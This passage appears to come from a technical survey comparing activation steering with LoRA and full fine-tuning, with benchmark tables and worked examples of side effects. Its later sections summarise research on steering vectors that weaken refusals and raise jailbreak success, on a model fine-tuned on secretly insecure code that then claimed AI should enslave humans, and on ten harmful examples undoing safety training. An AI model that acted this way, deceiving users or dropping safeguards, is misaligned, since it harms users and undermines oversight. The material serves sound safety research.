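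Some of the lost relevance probably comes from the training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations under instructions to bring in the concept even if this made them somewhat less coherent. A model that imitates them may learn to stray from the question as well as to mention the concept. Demonstrations that answer the question properly might reduce this side effect without changing the method.

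Weak steering sometimes improved other abilities. On the 2B model, adding small amounts of some vectors raised MMLU accuracy, while subtracting the same vectors gave no improvement or lowered accuracy. The gain therefore depended on the vector's direction and would not have come from just any small disturbance. A method's rank on one side effect did not reliably predict its rank on others, especially for false refusals, so a team has to measure each side effect it cares about.

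### Interference after 10 demonstrations

Hsu and colleagues tested how training a model for one task with only 10 demonstrations affects its performance on others. They steered or fine-tuned the model toward step-by-step reasoning, refusing unsafe requests, or complying with harmful requests, then tested it on all 11 of their tasks with prompts that stated what each task required.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Target accuracy comes from the main experiment, whose prompts do not ask for the wanted behavior. The last column is the average change across the 11 tasks, in percentage points.

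| Target | Method | Target accuracy | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed-coefficient steering | 54 | −13.5 |
| | Contextual steering | 92 | −6.5 |
| | LoRA | 80 | −2.7 |
| | ReFT | 82 | −7.0 |
| Safety refusals | Fixed-coefficient steering | 90 | −12.2 |
| | Contextual steering | 95 | −7.8 |
| | LoRA | 100 | −21.7 |
| | ReFT | 98 | −22.2 |
| Harmful compliance | Fixed-coefficient steering | 66 | +1.1 |
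| | Contextual steering | 84 | −18.7 |
| | LoRA | 1 | −67.2 |
| | ReFT | 0 | −67.5 |

For reasoning, LoRA had a larger effect than fixed-coefficient steering and did less damage. Some of the damage from steering was to reasoning itself, since adding the vector lowered accuracy from 88 to 58 percent when the prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. A coefficient that helps with one prompt can therefore be too strong for another.

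For refusals, LoRA did more damage but also reached a higher accuracy on the target, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do less damage at equal accuracy. Contextual steering did less damage than fixed-coefficient steering and was also more accurate, so that comparison is clearer. The damage also varies greatly by task. The refusal vector lowered translation scores by 91 points and LoRA lowered them by 60, but on changing the sentiment of a review, the vector lowered scores by only 11 points and LoRA by 79. Some of these losses may be desirable, because the researchers note that a model trained to refuse may decline to summarize adult content.

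The harmful-compliance results are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because LoRA seems to have learned from the truncated demonstrations to write only the opening of a response, whatever the task. Its accuracy fell to zero on arithmetic, translation and general instructions, and it still failed at the target behavior.

The averages also include the target task, so they understate the side effects of any method that does well on it. In the last group, steering gains 1.1 points on average with the target included but loses 4.2 points on the other ten tasks alone. For reasoning and refusals, excluding the target doesn't change whether LoRA or fixed-coefficient steering did less damage.

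The same pattern mostly held on the other models. When the target was refusals, fixed-coefficient steering did less damage than LoRA on all four models. LoRA did less damage on all three Llama models when the target was reasoning. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, where performance fell by 1.6 points with steering toward reasoning and 4.7 with LoRA. As in the main experiment, the steering methods had labeled prompts that LoRA did not use.

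Training settings could also change the ranking. For refusals on Llama 3.1 8B, raising ReFT's rank from 1 to 8 and cutting its learning rate by two-thirds reduced the average loss from 22.2 to 5.8 points, less than either steering method's. LoRA's loss fell from 21.7 to 15.7. Adding parameters therefore doesn't necessarily increase the damage, although the lower learning rate may account for most of the improvement.

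Side effects also depend on the steering direction. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the probe's directions with random ones, the average loss from contextual steering toward reasoning rose from 3.1 to 11.8 points across the four models. For the other two targets, random directions caused larger losses on some models and smaller losses on others.

### How steering can divert attention

Luo and colleagues traced one kind of damage to how query steering shifts attention scores, as described earlier. Attention weights must add up to 1, so if a token's score drops relative to the others, it gets less attention and passes on less of its information. In a word problem, that token may hold a number needed for the answer, such as a price.

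Suppose that the price has a score of 4 and 20 unimportant tokens have scores of 0. Each token's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, so the price gets

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 20) ≈ 0.73

of the attention. If steering lowers the price's score by 1 and raises the others by 1, its share becomes

e³ / (e³ + 20e) ≈ 0.27

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a modest shift can move most of a head's attention to tokens that don't matter.

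Luo and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by steering Llama 3.1 8B toward seeking power and giving it 100 grade-school math problems. They counted how often it wrongly answered that a problem lacked necessary information.

| Method | Correct answers | Wrongly said information was missing | Power-seeking score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 75% | 0% | 1.15 |
| Plain query steering | 53% | 11% | 2.50 |
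| SKOP | 70% | 1% | 2.43 |

SKOP, which removes the most disruptive parts of the vector, cut the error from 11 percent to 1 percent and raised accuracy from 53 to 70 percent. The comparison with plain steering is fair because both versions produced nearly the same amount of power-seeking. Missing information can't fully explain the damage. Plain steering lost 22 correct answers, and the 11 false claims would account for only half of that loss even if each had spoiled an otherwise correct answer.

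Direct measurements of attention support the explanation. Luo and colleagues measured how much attention a head's most attended tokens lost, counting each head at each generated token as one case. The loss was at least 10 percentage points in 31 percent of cases with plain steering and in 10 percent with SKOP. It was at least 25 points in 10 percent of cases with plain steering and in 1 percent with SKOP.

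SKOP helped by changing the vector's direction rather than by making it shorter. As a test, the researchers shortened the original vector to the same length in the affected heads without removing any particular direction. Truthfulness was almost identical, at 64.5 against 64.1 with SKOP, but average accuracy on commonsense and mathematics was only 36.4 percent, against 62.6 percent with SKOP.

The researchers also split the vector in the affected heads into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and steered with each part alone. The kept part produced 88 percent of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21 percent of its loss of ability. The removed part produced a fifth of the gain and 63 percent of the loss. Most of the benefit and most of the harm came from different directions, so a correction could remove most of the harm and keep most of the benefit. When the researchers tried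 to prevent every change in attention, the steering effect largely disappeared, because query steering works by changing attention.

Long inputs give a steered model more irrelevant tokens to attend to. In texts of about 16,000 tokens, the unmodified model found a hidden piece of information 97.8 percent of the time. Steering it to put its answers in quotation marks lowered this rate to 72.6 percent, while with SKOP it fell to 88.2 percent. Testing only short prompts could miss much of this damage.

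The explanation applies directly only to query steering. Adding a vector to the whole activation changes queries, keys, values and the MLP's input together, so it may cause damage in other ways that SKOP would not fix.

### Steering and safety

Steering with a vector for one behavior can change safety behaviors that seem unrelated to it. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested several steering methods on three models with 18 datasets, covering refusal, bias, hallucination, social behavior and other aspects of safety. Improving one aspect often changed others considerably. For example, steering a model to accept harmful requests frequently worsened its moral judgments, and steering against hallucination shifted some models' political views to the left and others' to the right. The difference in means was consistently effective at changing the targeted behaviors, but no method avoided these side effects.

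*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) looked more closely at jailbreaks. Steering vectors reliably changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, and the effect grew with model size. The study traces this to interference with refusal, which many models represent partly along a single direction. If d is the steering vector and u is the refusal direction with length 1, one can remove their overlap with

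d′ = d − (d·u)u

This reduced the disturbance but did not fully restore the original safety level. The vectors also made models refuse more harmless requests, even though they could weaken refusal of harmful ones.

A later study, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), suggests that removing one direction isn't enough because the part of a steering vector that harms safety extends beyond any single known direction. The study finds that this part is geometrically separable from the part that produces the wanted behavior, much as Luo and colleagues found for attention. A team could therefore reduce the harm and keep the effect, but it would need safety data to find what to remove, as well as examples of the target behavior.

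### Forgetting and emergent misalignment

The best-known side effect of fine-tuning is forgetting, in which a model loses abilities that the new training data don't exercise. The training loss measures only the new behavior, so an update can overwrite weights that other tasks rely on.

Biderman and colleagues also measured forgetting when they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. They tested the fine-tuned models on commonsense and science questions. LoRA preserved more of the original ability than full fine-tuning, and forgetting tended to grow as training went on. But LoRA had also learned less of the new subject in many of their settings, which partly explains why it forgot less. Increasing steering strength involves the same trade-off between a larger intended effect and more side effects.

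Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves outside the task it was trained on. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

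A control experiment suggests that the hostile answers probably did not come from simple damage to the model. Training on the same insecure code did not produce them when the user in the training examples requested the code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code. A team that fine-tunes on a narrow set of flawed responses should therefore test the model on questions far from the training topic.

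More fine-tuning data can make side effects worse. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on 500 different examples were much less misaligned than models trained on 6,000, even though the 500 were repeated to keep the number of updates about the same. In Luo and colleagues' truthfulness experiment, LoRA also reduced general ability more as the number of examples grew.

Even a small dataset can damage a model's safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid its safety training. The paper also found that fine-tuning on harmless datasets could weaken refusals, though less severely. The damage therefore depends on the content of the examples as well as their number. Mixing in examples of the behaviors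 a team wants to keep, such as ordinary refusals and helpful answers, helps preserve them.

### Steering during fine-tuning

Steering can also prevent side effects of fine-tuning. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) computed difference-in-means vectors for three unwanted traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). A language model turned a written description of each trait into opposing instructions, for example to be sycophantic and to be honest, and the vector came from the difference between the responses to each. Therefore, no one had to collect labeled examples by hand.

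They then fine-tuned two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on datasets that encouraged these traits, some openly and some through flawed answers in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. Fine-tuning moved the models' activations along the trait vectors, and models whose activations moved further showed more of the trait.

Subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait while the fine-tuned model was in use reduced the trait, but strong steering also lowered the models' general knowledge scores. The researchers therefore tried adding the vector during training and removing it afterward.

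A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose that the training data fit best when the activation moves a distance s toward sycophancy. The weights supply a shift w and the steering vector supplies α, so training pushes toward

w + α = s, or w = s − α

Without steering, the weights have to supply the whole shift, so the model becomes sycophantic. If the vector already supplies the whole shift (α = s), training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the model has no added sycophancy once the vector is removed. This holds less cleanly in a real network because the weights can learn the trait in ways that one vector doesn't match.

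In the experiments, steering during training limited all three traits and preserved general knowledge better than steering afterward. Adding vectors at several layers worked better than adding them at one. The finished model needs no steering when deployed, so a vector can't interfere with its attention or its refusals during use.

The method works only against traits that a team thinks to look for. It could also block useful learning. If the training data have a warm tone and the sycophancy vector partly represents warmth, the model may learn less warmth as well as less sycophancy. The vector adds no protection against forgetting beyond what the training data provide, so a team would still have to test the model's other abilities.

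### Undoing and adjusting a change

Steering is the easiest change to undo, because removing the vector restores the original model exactly. Removing a LoRA correction does the same if the team has kept it separate from the weights. If the team has merged it, they have to subtract it or return to a saved copy. Undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes for a large model.

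A team can scale full fine-tuning after training, just as it can steering and LoRA. With W₀ as the original weights, the adjustable forms are

steering: h + αd

LoRA: W₀ + sBA

full fine-tuning: W₀ + s(W − W₀)

where W is the fine-tuned weights and s is a multiplier. Setting s to 0.5 applies half of the weight change, although it won't necessarily produce half of the effect. Steering makes this most convenient, since a team can choose a different α for each request without changing the weights. Prompting has no such dial. Someone can ask for "a little" less flattery, but the model decides what that means.

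Lowering a method's strength reduces side effects mostly by giving up some of the wanted effect. It also doesn't help if the damage is already severe at the strength the task requires. If Yang and colleagues had tested LoRA and full fine-tuning at several multipliers, they could have compared them with steering over a range of effects instead of at one point each.

Sun and colleagues' edits are easier to deploy than steering but less flexible. The edited model runs at its normal speed on standard software. The team can still subtract the edit to recover the original model, but everyone who uses the edited copy gets the edit at the same strength.
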